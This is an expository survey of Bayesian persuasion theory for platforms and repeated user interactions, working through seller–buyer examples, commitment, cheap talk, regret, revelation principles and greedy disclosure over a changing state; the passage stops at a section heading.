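# Bayesian persuasion in repeated interactions between platforms and users

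## Persuasion with a single message

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influence through information. A sender has or can obtain information that a receiver would like to have before she acts. The sender cannot pay or compel the receiver, and can influence her only by choosing what she learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model, opening with the case of a prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call before a judge gives a verdict. An online platform that recommends goods, videos or routes is in much the same position, except that it meets its users repeatedly, while the prosecutor in the model meets the judge once. Models of repeated persuasion use the same terms as the single-encounter model, and economists compare their results with its result.

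The *state* is the fact that matters to the receiver but that she does not know, such as the quality of a product. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to each state before hearing anything. A *signalling policy* is a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state. The sender announces the policy before learning the state, and the policy then produces a message without further intervention by the sender. The receiver knows the policy, so she can work out how often this message comes with each state. Her updated belief is her *posterior*, and she takes the action that is best for her given that belief.

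### A seller and a buyer

Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, use an example small enough to solve by hand. A seller offers a unit that is worth either 3 or 1 to a buyer. The price is fixed at 2, so the buyer gains 1 from a good unit and loses 1 on a bad one. One unit in three is good, and both sides know this. The seller earns 1 from any sale, whatever the quality, and nothing otherwise. The buyer breaks even when the unit is as likely to be good as bad, so she buys if her posterior is at least 1/2. (The model settles ties in the sender's favour.)

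With no information, the buyer still believes that a unit is good with probability 1/3, and she does not buy. If the seller truthfully tells her whether each unit is good, she buys only the good ones, and the seller makes a sale one time in three.

The seller can do better by recommending some bad units along with the good ones. Suppose 100 of 300 units are good, and the seller sends the message "buy" for all the good units and a share x of the 200 bad ones. When the buyer receives this message, the posterior probability that the unit is good is 100/(100 + 200x), or 1/(1 + 2x). This is at least 1/2 as long as x is at most 1/2.

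| Share of bad units recommended | Belief after "buy" | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (truth-telling) | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (recommend everything) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

At x = 1/2 the seller makes a sale two times in three, twice the truth-telling rate. If x is any higher, the buyer never buys. At x = 1/2 she knows that half of the recommended units are bad, and she buys because a one-half chance of a good unit is just enough. She is exactly as well off as if the seller had said nothing, since her gains on 100 good units cancel her losses on 100 bad ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example has the same structure. The judge knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, yet under the prosecutor's best investigation she convicts 60 percent of all defendants.

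### Beliefs that average back to the prior

Trying out values of x works for one seller, but the general method is to work with the buyer's beliefs instead of the messages. Under the seller's best policy, the buyer's belief that the unit is good ends at 1/2 with probability 2/3 and at 0 with probability 1/3, so its average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, which is her prior. Under truth-telling, it ends at 1 with probability 1/3 and at 0 with probability 2/3, which also averages 1/3. By the laws of probability, the chances that a unit is good after each message, weighted by how often that message occurs, must add up to the overall chance that a unit is good. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors with this property *Bayes plausible*.

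Their first proposition adds the converse, that any Bayes-plausible set of posteriors can be produced by some policy. A sender can therefore give a rational receiver any set of beliefs that averages to the prior. The probability of sending a message in a given state is that state's probability under the desired posterior, times how often the posterior should occur, divided by the state's prior probability. For a belief of 1/2 that should occur two times in three, the recommendation rate is (1/2 × 2/3)/(1/3) = 1 for good units and (1/2 × 2/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 for bad ones, which is the policy in the table.

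The seller's payoff can be graphed as a function v of the buyer's belief μ, where v(μ) is 0 if μ is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A policy with two messages picks two points on this graph, and its average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior, 1/3. Truth-telling picks (0, 0) and (1, 1), which gives an average payoff of 1/3. The best policy picks (0, 0) and (1/2, 1), which gives 2/3. No policy can do better, because v(μ) is never larger than 2μ, so the average payoff is at most twice the average posterior, which must equal 1/3 by Bayes plausibility.

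The line just used is part of the *concave envelope* of v, the lowest concave curve that is never below v. Here the envelope V equals 2μ for μ up to 1/2 and 1 after that. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that in any problem with finitely many states, the most a sender can earn is the value of V at the prior, called the *commitment payoff*, and that persuasion helps the sender exactly when this value is above v at the prior. They credit Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler with having developed very similar mathematics earlier, for infinitely repeated games in which one player knows more than the other.

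Sometimes a sender does best to reveal everything or nothing. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a politician sets policy at her best estimate of what is good for society. When the best policy for society shifts by one unit, the lobbyist's ideal policy shifts by α. Apart from terms the lobbyist cannot influence, its payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's estimate. If α is above 1/2, this payoff curves upward and the lobbyist does best to reveal everything. If α is below 1/2, it curves downward and the lobbyist does best to reveal nothing. The size of the lobbyist's fixed bias away from the public interest does not affect this result.

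Two features of the seller's policy carry over to many other settings. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is sure that it is the right one, so a buyer who walks away never misses a good unit. When she takes the action the sender wants, she is, under mild conditions, indifferent between it and another action. This indifference makes the optimal policy fragile, as the discussion of several assumptions below shows.

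### The same problem as obedient recommendations

Many repeated models start from an equivalent form of the seller's problem, in which the messages are recommended actions. Suppose a policy used ten messages, six of which led the buyer to buy. The seller could replace those six with a single message, "buy". Buying was best for the buyer after each of the six, so it is still best when she knows only that one of them occurred. The seller therefore loses nothing by sending only recommendations, provided the buyer wants to follow them. This condition is called *obedience*.

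Let g and b be the probabilities that the seller recommends a good and a bad unit. The buyer obeys "buy" if

(1/3) × g × 1 + (2/3) × b × (−1) ≥ 0, that is, g ≥ 2b.

She obeys "don't buy" if g ≥ 2b − 1, which follows from the first condition. The seller maximises its sales, g/3 + 2b/3, within these limits by choosing g = 1 and b = 1/2. The goal and the constraints are linear, so a computer can solve much larger versions as a routine linear program.

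*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) calls any rule of this kind that satisfies obedience a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, and the definition extends to many receivers who affect one another. These rules describe every outcome that some arrangement of information could produce, regardless of who arranged it or why. For the seller, they form a triangle whose corners are no information (g = b = 0), full information (g = 1, b = 0) and the seller's favourite (g = 1, b = 1/2).

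The sender's motives affect only which point in the triangle it picks. The buyer's surplus is (g − 2b)/3, so she gains nothing on the edge where obedience just holds. A platform that valued the buyer's surplus as well as its sales would choose from the same triangle. It would keep recommending half of the bad units until it valued a unit of her surplus more than a sale, and would then switch to full honesty.

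### What the single encounter takes for granted

Everything so far rests on five assumptions that repeated interaction undermines: the sender is bound to its announced policy, there is only one decision, both sides start from the same known prior, the receiver hears nothing from anyone else, and she updates her beliefs correctly.

Binding commitment is the most important assumption. Without it, a seller facing a single buyer would recommend every unit and the buyer would ignore the recommendations, which is why credibility in repeated models often has to come from a public record. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases where law, contract or open procedure binds the sender, such as a school with a grading policy or an agency with a formula for scoring hospitals. They also show that no other form of communication gives the sender a higher payoff, so the commitment payoff is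 still an upper bound when the sender cannot commit.

A recommender system resembles the hospital formula in that it applies one piece of code to millions of cases. But the platform can rewrite the code overnight, and users do not see it. Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, warned that even useful information may do little good if platforms bury it in their terms of service. A platform can also change what a message means. X, formerly Twitter, turned its blue check mark from a sign of verification into a paid feature, as EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025) recounts. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the European Commission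 judged the mark misleading, which was one of three grounds for the fine.

The seller above does not need full commitment, though. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) suppose that the receiver sees only how often each message is sent, not the policy itself. The seller could then secretly swap recommended good units for bad ones and keep the share of "buy" messages at two thirds, but it would gain nothing, because it earns 1 per sale either way. Lin and Liu's used-car dealer does gain from such a swap. It values an unsold good car at 1 and an unsold bad one at 0, so it prefers to fail good cars and pass an equal number of bad ones. Buyers foresee this, and no car sells. A platform that takes a higher commission on worse goods has the same incentive to recommend bad goods in place of good ones.

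Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, split commitment into three parts: the receiver knows which tests the sender ran, the sender discloses every result, and the sender cannot fabricate results. They keep only the last and still recover the full commitment payoff under fairly general conditions. Suppose the seller runs one test or two with equal chance, the buyer cannot tell which, and the seller shows her a pass whenever it has one. If each test passes every good unit and half of the bad ones, too many bad units end up with a pass, and the buyer stops buying. If each test instead passes only about 38 percent of bad units, half of the bad units end up with a pass, and the seller again makes a sale two times in three. The buyer allows for failures the seller may have hidden, and the stricter test offsets this. The result requires hard evidence, and a line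 reading "recommended for you" has no test result behind it that a user could inspect. Payments may substitute for such evidence. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that enforceable promises of payment, privately randomised, can give a sender the same best payoff with no commitment to a disclosure policy.

Users may not know a platform's policy even if the platform keeps to it. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies receivers who estimate the policy from past rounds. Its bound on the sender's loss grows as the posteriors approach the point where the receiver would change her decision. The seller's best policy puts the buyer's posterior after a "buy" recommendation exactly at that point. Suppose the buyer judges "buy" by the share of past recommended units that turned out good. For any odd number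 of such units, the chance that at least half were good is exactly one half. She therefore ignores about half of the recommendations, however long the record is, and sales fall to roughly 1/3, no better than under truth-telling.

The assumption that the receiver makes only one decision fits a visitor who buys a mattress and never returns, but it fits a video feed poorly. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) studies a sender who needs time to make its case to a receiver for whom listening takes effort and who may stop at any moment. If the sender's policy left her with no surplus, as the seller's does, she would have no reason to listen.

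Kamenica and Gentzkow find a common prior natural when the state is the match between one consumer's tastes and a product, since neither side may know much about it at the outset. But a platform with years of sales data knows more about base rates than a newcomer. If one unit in three is good but the buyer thinks it is one in four, the policy that recommends half of the bad units would raise her belief that a recommended unit is good only to 2/5, and the seller would sell nothing. In Galperti (2015), the persuader knows of possibilities to which the audience assigns zero probability. If one of them comes to light, Bayes' rule does not determine what the audience should believe next.

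Users also read reviews elsewhere. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) describes a marketing platform that observes only whether its customers buy, not what they have read. Suppose an outside review matches the true quality 60 percent of the time. If a recommendation leaves a buyer's belief at exactly 1/2, any bad review pushes it lower, and half of the seller's recommendations fail. A seller that knows how accurate the reviews are does best by recommending only a third of the bad units. That raises the buyer's belief after "buy" to 0.6, high enough that she still buys after a bad review, and brings sales to 5/9.

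The result depends on whether the platform can see the review the buyer read. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, compare a sender who knows the receiver's outside information with one who does not, and find that the first can bring about more outcomes. A seller who could see the review would recommend three quarters of the bad units to buyers who had read a good review and a third of them to the rest. Half of all bad units would then be recommended, as before, and sales would return to 2/3. A weak outside source therefore protects the buyer only while the platform cannot observe it, and a platform that tracks its users across the web may be able to.

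The last assumption is that the buyer updates her beliefs correctly. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) shows that the concave-envelope method still works for a large class of mistaken updating rules, once the sender allows for the mistake. For example, a buyer might move only half as far from her prior as the evidence warrants. To raise her belief to 1/2, the seller must offer evidence that would bring a correct updater to 2/3. It therefore recommends only a quarter of the bad units, and she keeps an average surplus of 1/6, where a perfect reasoner would keep none. A buyer who moves twice as far as she should is worse off than with no seller. The seller can recommend 70 percent of the bad units to her, so it makes a sale four times in five and she loses 2/15 on average. All of this assumes that the sender knows which mistake the buyer makes. But non-Bayesian users differ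 from one another, so an AI system tuned to one fixed model of how people update has no guarantee of doing well across a mixed population, according to *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026). *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) points out that reducing everything to recommendations can also fail, because a biased user may react differently to one message that merges six than to each of the six separately.

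### Sorting the repeated models

Once the encounter repeats, the models multiply quickly, and three questions sort most of them.

In Best and Quigley's full model, the seller is long-lived and a new buyer arrives each round. Each buyer cares only about the unit in front of her, so the seller can influence her only through what she believes about it. A long-lived user, by contrast, can turn down a recommendation that is worth following today if doing so gets her better information tomorrow.

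The effect of a message on later rounds depends on whether the state persists. In Best and Quigley's model, quality is drawn afresh each round, so a buyer learns from past rounds only how far to trust the seller, not whether the current unit is good. When the state lasts, each posterior becomes the next round's prior. If a buyer is certain that a product is bad and will never change, no further message can change her mind. If the product may improve, her belief that it is good rises again without any message, and the seller has to decide when to send another.

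Models of repeated persuasion differ in whether the sender can commit, and for how long. Probine and colleagues let the sender fix one policy for every round, while Che and colleagues let neither side commit to any future action. Commitment matters more here than with a single message because a sender that can bind itself over many rounds can use information as a reward, promising to reveal more later to a user who does what it wants now, as Bergemann and Morris note of dynamic models in general. A platform that can commit to this week's ranking rule but not next year's falls between these two cases, and what counts as a solution there depends on which of its promises a user has reason to believe.

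## What counts as a solution when persuasion repeats

A platform that meets the same user every day could repeat the best single-message policy. Whether this works depends on how the state changes between days. If each day brings a new unit whose quality is independent of the last one's, the days are separate problems, and the seller from the single encounter makes a sale with probability two-thirds each day. If the quality stays the same, the seller loses sales by repeating the policy.

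### One product, two days

Suppose the product is a food supplement that a user can buy on day one and again on day two. It is good with probability 1/3, its quality does not change, and she cannot tell from taking it whether it works. Each day, her payoffs and the seller's are the same as before.

On day one the seller uses the best one-shot policy, so the buyer's belief ends at 1/2 after "buy" and at 0 after "don't buy". On day two the seller draws a new message from the same policy.

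| Messages on days one and two | Chance if good | Chance if bad | Overall chance | Belief that it is good | Sale on day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy, buy | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | yes |
| buy, don't buy | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | no |
| don't buy, buy | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | no |
| don't buy, don't buy | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | no |

The seller makes a sale with probability 2/3 on day one but only 1/2 on day two. If it had sent no message on day two, the user's belief would have stayed at 1/2 or 0, and the probability of a sale would have stayed at 2/3. The second message never persuades a user who would not have bought, and it sometimes deters one who would have. After two "buy" messages, her belief is 2/3, which is higher than the seller needs to make a sale. The seller loses 1/6 of a sale on average, and the user gains the same amount as surplus.

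The platform does worse as the days go on. On day n the user buys only if every draw so far has come up "buy", which has probability 1/3 + (2/3)/2ⁿ. This probability is 5/12 on day three and falls towards 1/3, the rate at which she would buy if the platform always told the truth.

The seller earns 4/3 over the two days by sending one message and then staying silent, and no plan earns more. The user can always refuse to buy on both days, so under any plan she accepts, she buys the bad product no more often, on average, than the good one. Expected sales of the good product are at most 2/3 over the two days, so expected total sales are at most 4/3.

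The seller therefore has to choose a plan for the whole sequence. Its options depend on what it can promise and how users respond, and researchers judge these plans by four standards.

### An optimal policy with obedience at every history

The most direct extension of the single encounter still commits the sender to a policy but lets that policy depend on the past. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a series of decisions in which each choice can affect the next situation.) Before the first round, the sender announces the probability of each recommendation for every possible history of public states and user actions. In each round, both sides see the public state, the sender also makes a private observation and sends a recommendation, and then the user acts. She knows the policy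 and all the probabilities.

A policy passes if, after every history and for every recommendation, the following holds:

payoff now from obeying + expected later payoff if she keeps obeying ≥ payoff now from another action + expected later payoff after disobeying.

The solution is the policy that earns the sender the most among those that pass. The last term depends on how the sender treats a user who has disobeyed, so the policy has to specify that too. Bernasconi and colleagues assume that the sender never gives such a user another recommendation.

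An example in *Information design in multistage games* (Makris and Renou, 2023) shows how much this term can matter. On each of two days, a user picks left, centre or right. Left always gives her 0, centre gives her 1 in one state, and right gives her 1 in the other. The state is the same on both days, and she does not see her payoffs along the way. In a single encounter, a sender could not persuade her to pick left, because one of the other options is better whatever she believes. Over two days, the sender can recommend left on day one and reveal the state on day two only if she complied. If the states are equally likely, complying gives her 0 + 1 and guessing on both days gives her 1/2 + 1/2, so she is willing to comply. If the odds are 60 to 40, guessing gives her 1.2, so she will not comply.

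The sender can therefore earn more than the one-shot commitment payoff when the user looks ahead and the sender can see what she does. In this example, a sender that profits only when she picks left earns nothing in a single encounter but averages 1/2 per day when the encounter repeats. This requires the threat to withhold information, because she would never pick left if information reached her on a fixed schedule regardless of her choices.

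Bernasconi and colleagues also prove that a policy based only on the current state can give the sender a strictly lower payoff than one that also uses the history, even though the simpler kind is enough when users are myopic. Two users may reach the same page after only one of them passed up something valuable to get there, and the sender has to reward that user but not the other. Storing the whole history would be unmanageable, so their method replaces it with a promised future payoff.

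### Equilibrium when nothing binds the sender

In repeated cheap talk, the sender announces no policy. Each round, it sees the state and sends any message it likes, and the user then acts. The usual standard is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which consists of a strategy for each side and a belief for the user after every possible history. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour after any history, including histories the strategies would never produce. The user's beliefs must follow Bayes' rule after every history that has positive probability under the strategies.

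Suppose the supplement seller says "don't buy" on day one, then announces on day two that this was a mistake. Unless the seller is bound to silence, this can happen, so a solution has to state what the user would then believe. Bayes' rule does not determine that belief if the announcement had probability zero. The weakest version of the solution concept allows any belief in that case. Makris and Renou use this version because it is simple, but acknowledge that some of its equilibria rest on unreasonable beliefs. A stricter version derives everyone's beliefs from one common system of conditional probabilities, so two people with the same information hold the same beliefs.

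A different standard suits very long relationships. A pair of payoffs is a *uniform equilibrium* payoff if, for every tolerance ε, there is a single pair of strategies that, for all sufficiently patient players, gives both sides payoffs within ε of the target and lets neither gain more than ε by deviating. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, applies this standard to an adviser who never learns whether the client took the advice and a client who never learns whether the advice was right, and so can only count messages.

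When the seller has a new unit each day, the buyer only needs to count its messages. Suppose she divides time into blocks of 300 days and allows 200 "buy" messages and 100 "don't buy" messages per block. She follows the seller's messages until one quota runs out, then treats every remaining message in the block as the other kind. A seller that says "buy" every day makes 200 sales in the first 200 days and none afterwards. It would also make exactly 200 sales by keeping to the policy that recommends half of the bad units, so it gains nothing by lying and can earn the full commitment payoff of 2/3 per day.

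The buyer bears the loss at the end of a block. Under the intended policy, the number of "buy" messages typically misses 200 by six or seven, so she overrides about 2 percent of messages, or about 0.2 percent in blocks of 30,000 days. On some of the days when she overrides the message, she has to buy a unit that the seller has told her is bad. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules this out, because the seller never sees her choice and she has no reason to act against her belief, but uniform equilibrium permits it, because the average loss approaches zero as the blocks grow.

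This small allowance raises the seller's predicted payoff from 0 to 2/3. Jain contrasts the result with earlier work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who found that under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, with fresh states and no feedback, repetition does not help a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state. The seller would then earn what it earns from one round of cheap talk, which is 0. Which prediction is better depends on whether the receiver would stick to a quota. A purchasing department with a fixed rule might, but a person who decides afresh each day probably would not.

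The quota controls only how often the seller uses each message, so it would not stop Lin and Liu's used-car dealer from swapping good cars for bad ones while keeping the message counts the same. Jain's result also requires a state that keeps changing, so it does not apply to the supplement.

### Regret when someone is learning

Each of these standards assumes that both sides know how often units are good. A seller that does not know has to try a policy, see what happens and adjust. A common measure of how well it does is *regret*. Over T rounds, regret against the commitment payoff is T times that payoff, minus what the seller actually earned. The commitment payoff here is what a bound seller would earn per round if it already knew everything the learning seller has to find out. A learning method succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that average regret per round goes to zero.

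Suppose the seller tells the truth for 300 rounds to estimate the share of good units. It makes about 100 sales instead of 200, a regret of 100. That loss alone would average 1/30 per round after 3,000 rounds and 1/300 after 30,000, but errors in the estimate add to it. If the seller puts the share of good units at 35 percent when the truth is one in three, it will recommend about 54 percent of the bad ones. A buyer who knows the true share will then believe that a recommended unit is good with probability 0.48, and will stop buying. To avoid this, a learning seller has to leave some margin, and bounds on regret measure the combined loss from the margin and the experiments.

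The choice of benchmark matters as much as the regret bound. A supplement seller that repeats the one-shot policy on both days earns 7/6. Its regret is zero measured against that same repeated policy and 1/6 measured against the best two-day plan. Low regret also does not make an outcome an equilibrium, because regret is calculated by assuming how users respond, and users may have reason to respond differently once they understand the method.

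### When recommendations are enough

When the sender and receiver interact only once, the sender loses nothing by sending only recommended actions. Such results are called *revelation principles*, and they make problems much smaller because the analyst does not have to consider every possible set of messages. With several rounds, they still hold in many cases, but only under certain conditions.

The recommendations have to come at every stage, not all at the start. In one of Makris and Renou's examples, put in marketplace terms, a supplier takes care or cuts corners, and a customer then decides whether to buy. If the customer buys, taking care gives each of them 2, while cutting corners gives the supplier 3 and the customer 0. A customer who declines gets 1. The supplier prefers to cut corners whatever the customer does, so if both receive their instructions in advance, the supplier cuts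 corners, the customer declines, and each gets 1.

A platform that sees what the supplier did can do better. It tells the supplier to take care half the time and to cut corners the other half, and recommends "buy" only if the supplier did as it was told. The customer is willing to obey because she gets 2 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages to the 1 she could get by declining. The supplier now earns 5/2. Makris and Renou prove in general that a mediator who knows everything that has happened and makes recommendations at every history can reproduce any outcome that information could bring about, as long as people who have obeyed so far want to keep obeying. The two-step method that Bergemann and Morris use for a single encounter therefore still works: the analyst first finds all attainable outcomes and then picks the sender's favourite.

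Makris and Renou take the order of moves as given, whereas *Sequential Information Design* (Doval and Ely, 2020) lets it vary and characterises every outcome that could arise under some order of moves and some information. Obedience to recommendations is then enough only if nobody can delegate her choice, everyone knows which action she is taking, and nobody can rule out some options first and choose among the rest later. The *Supplement to "Sequential Information Design"* (Doval and Ely, 2020) gives a counterexample for each condition. In one, a player has a safe option worth 2 and another worth at most 1. She would never obey a recommendation to take the worse option, but she may take it if she has already given up the safe one. A user who cancels a rival service before deciding how to use its replacement could be in a similar position.

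A further difficulty is what people would do after a surprise. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, use sequential equilibrium, a demanding standard that requires beliefs after a surprise to be explainable by small, independent mistakes. They find that recommendations are enough when there is only one user, or when there is a stream of users who each act once and whose payoffs depend only on the state and their own action. These two cases cover most models of a platform that advises individuals.

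When several users act repeatedly and affect one another, recommending actions may not be enough to sustain the behavior the mediator wants. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, the mediator gets one player to follow recommendations by threatening that a second player will punish her. The second player is willing to punish only if he is convinced that she took a particular self-defeating action and then observed a particular signal. Only she knows the signal, and she would not report the one that gets her punished. When he is told to punish, he therefore puts the probability of that case at no more than one half and refuses, so the threat fails. One extra message fixes this, a "free pass" telling her in advance that the mediator will ignore her reports. With a free pass she has no reason to lie, and he can explain an instruction to punish by supposing that she had received one. The mediator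 never sends the free pass in equilibrium, but the second player can hold this belief because the message is available.

An analyst can usually avoid building such messages explicitly. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that it is enough to delete the actions that no reasonable belief could justify and then look for ordinary equilibria in recommendations. Makris and Renou instead limit which recommendations the mediator may make at each history. Within those limits, a user must be willing to obey even if she has disobeyed before. A full solution must therefore specify what the sender recommends to a user who has disobeyed and what that user then believes.

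These principles concern recommendations from a source that has no stake in the outcome and can follow any rule. They do not automatically apply to a sender that can change its mind. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) has a comparable result for weaker commitment, but there the private information is held by the other party rather than the designer, the reverse of a platform advising a user.

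### Commitment within a round and across rounds

A sender with commitment *within a round* cannot misreport the result of its current policy, but can choose any policy in the next round. A sender with commitment *across rounds* must also do what it has said it will do in later rounds, including carrying out any promised rewards and threatened punishments.

The supplement seller needs only the first kind. After "buy" on day one, the user's belief is 1/2 and she will buy again if she hears nothing more, so the seller has no reason to send another message. After "don't buy", no message can help the seller. The same reasoning applies to myopic users in general, because promises don't affect their choices and the sender therefore has none to break.

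The offer to the user choosing between left, centre and right is different, because a sender bound only within each round would break it. Suppose the sender earns 1 when she picks left and 1/4 when she picks centre. Once she has picked left on day one, revealing the state on day two as promised would lead her to pick centre only half of the time, which is worth 1/8 to the sender. Revealing nothing would leave her indifferent between centre and right, which is worth 1/4 to the sender if she settles ties in its favour. The sender would therefore reveal nothing. She foresees this and picks centre on both days, so the sender earns 1/2 in total, compared with 9/8 if it could bind itself across rounds.

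The sender does not always need to commit across rounds, even when the user is far-sighted. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) studies a user who chooses when to stop listening and then takes one irreversible action, such as buying a house. With commitment across rounds, the sender can stay silent until it says "stop now and do this". The paper shows that, whatever the two sides want, the sender can do just as well with a policy that reveals as much as possible along the way and that it never has a reason to abandon. Because the sender cannot take information back, the user could already do well by stopping, so the sender has to keep supplying useful information to keep her listening.

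Their result does not extend to users who act repeatedly, as most users of a feed or a shop do. *Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) studies such a user when the state keeps changing. Even when the user knows the current state, the sender keeps some influence by threatening to conceal future changes. That threat depends on commitment across rounds. A platform that can commit to this week's ranking rule but not next year's can therefore be analysed as fully committed if its users are myopic or make a single lasting decision. It cannot be analysed that way if it relies on distant rewards.

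The last column of the table gives sales per day for the seller with a new unit each day.

| Solution concept | Commitment | What the analyst checks | Setting it suits | Seller's sales per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal history-dependent policy | Across rounds | Obedience after every history, then the sender's payoff | A binding, published rule and far-sighted users | 2/3 |
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium of cheap talk | None | Best choices after every history, with Bayes' rule where it applies | A sender free to say anything and users who decide afresh each round | 0 if neither side gets feedback |
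| Uniform equilibrium | None | Gains from deviating below any chosen tolerance | Very long relationships in which receivers follow statistical rules | Arbitrarily close to 2/3 |
| Regret against the commitment payoff | Usually within each round | Total shortfall from the benchmark | Unknown base rates or tastes | 2/3 minus a loss that shrinks if learning succeeds |

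## Releasing information over time about a changing state

The food supplement in the two-day example never changed, so one message was enough. Most of what a platform reports on changes over time, as when a restaurant loses its cook or a supplier improves its stock. A user's belief then drifts between messages, and the platform has to decide how much to reveal each time.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, study this problem with an adviser who collects a fixed fee whenever an investor invests. The investor is myopic, meaning she invests whenever her expected gain that day is at least zero. This assumption suits a large crowd of users or a new user each day. The state follows a *Markov chain*, meaning the chance of each state tomorrow depends only on the state today. The investor knows these chances but learns about the actual state only from the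 adviser, who commits to a policy within each round. The model also assumes that her choices do not alter the state, which is doubtful for a feed that shapes its users' tastes.

### What each belief is worth to the seller

Take the seller from the single encounter, with a price of 2 and units worth 3 or 1, and let quality persist. Each night there is a 20 percent chance of a shock, such as a change of supplier. After a shock, quality is good with probability 1/3, whatever it was before. Without a shock it stays the same. The buyer remembers every message but, as with the supplement, cannot tell from using a unit whether it was good. If her belief after today's message is q, then tomorrow morning it will be

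φ(q) = 1/3 + 0.8 × (q − 1/3).

Every night her belief moves a fifth of the way to 1/3, the long-run chance that a unit is good. A belief of 1/2 falls to 7/15, and a belief of 0 rises to 1/15.

Past messages affect future sales only through the buyer's current belief, so the seller can plan by working out what each belief is worth. Let V(p) be the highest discounted share of days with a sale that the seller can achieve from a morning belief of p, where δ is the weight of tomorrow relative to today. Then

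V(p) = max [(1 − δ) × chance of a sale today + δ × average of V(φ(q))],

where the seller can choose any distribution of posteriors q that averages to p. Without the second term, this is the one-shot problem.

V is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below a line segment joining two of its points. Suppose p lies halfway between two other beliefs. The seller could start with a message that moves the buyer to one or the other with equal probability, and then follow the best plan for the resulting belief. V(p) is therefore at least the average of the values at those two beliefs. The same argument works for any other weights.

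Because V is concave, revealing information today can lower the seller's expected future payoff but never raise it. A message spreads out tomorrow's morning beliefs without changing their average. If the buyer is already going to buy, a message cannot improve today's outcome either, so the seller does best to stay silent. It can still tell her anything useful tomorrow. The seller faces a trade-off only when the buyer is not going to buy, because a message may win a sale today but lose sales later.

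### The greedy policy

The simplest way to settle this conflict is to ignore the future and solve the one-shot problem each day, starting from the buyer's current belief. Under this *greedy policy*, the seller sends nothing when the buyer is already going to buy. Otherwise, the seller makes a sale that day as likely as possible while revealing no more than that requires. Renault and colleagues point out that the policy depends neither on the seller's patience nor on how the state moves, although the seller still has to know how the state moves to work out what the buyer believes.

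In the example, the buyer's belief starts at 1/3. On day one, the seller recommends half of the bad units, as it would in a single encounter. From day two, the seller's policy depends on the previous day's message.

| Yesterday's message | Belief this morning | Share of bad units recommended | Chance of a sale today |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy | 7/15 | 7/8 | 14/15 |
| don't buy | 1/15 | 1/14 | 2/15 |

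Over time, runs of sales must end as often as they begin. If s is the share of days with a sale, then s × 1/15 = (1 − s) × 2/15, so s = 2/3, the same rate as in a single encounter. But a run of sales lasts 15 days on average and a run of refusals lasts 7.5, compared with 3 days and 1.5 if quality were independent from day to day.

A seller that ignored the history would do much worse. Suppose it always recommended good units and recommended bad ones half the time. After a "don't buy", the buyer would know that the product was bad and probably still is, and it would take four "buy" messages in a row to get her to buy again. The seller would make a sale on about 32 percent of days, slightly fewer than if it always told the truth.

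The greedy policy also recommends half of all bad units on average, but it recommends seven in eight during a run of sales and one in fourteen otherwise. If a platform published only the average, a user would learn little about how far to trust today's message. As in the single encounter, she gains nothing from the messages, so she would leave if reading them took any effort.

### Why two states are enough for greed to work

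No policy can beat the greedy one in this example. Whatever the seller reveals, the buyer's belief averages 1/3 each day, so the one-shot limit of 2/3 on the chance of a sale applies every day. The greedy policy always reaches this limit, so giving up a sale today could not lead to extra sales later.

Renault and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal in every two-state problem of this kind, whatever the starting belief and however patient the sender. This holds even if the state tends to flip from day to day. If the long-run chance of a good unit were 2/3 instead of 1/3, the buyer's belief would drift upwards once it reached 1/2, and she would buy every day without another message.

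The theorem assumes that later days never count for more than earlier ones. Suppose the long-run chance is 2/3, the buyer's belief is 0.4 and only two days remain. The greedy policy makes a sale with probability 0.80 today and 0.85 tomorrow. If the seller says nothing today, it makes no sale, but the buyer's belief drifts up to 0.45, which raises the chance of a sale tomorrow to 0.91. Silence is better if a sale tomorrow is worth more than 15 times a sale today. Few sellers would be in that position, though a shop that earns nearly all its income in one holiday week might be.

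### How a third state can make waiting worthwhile

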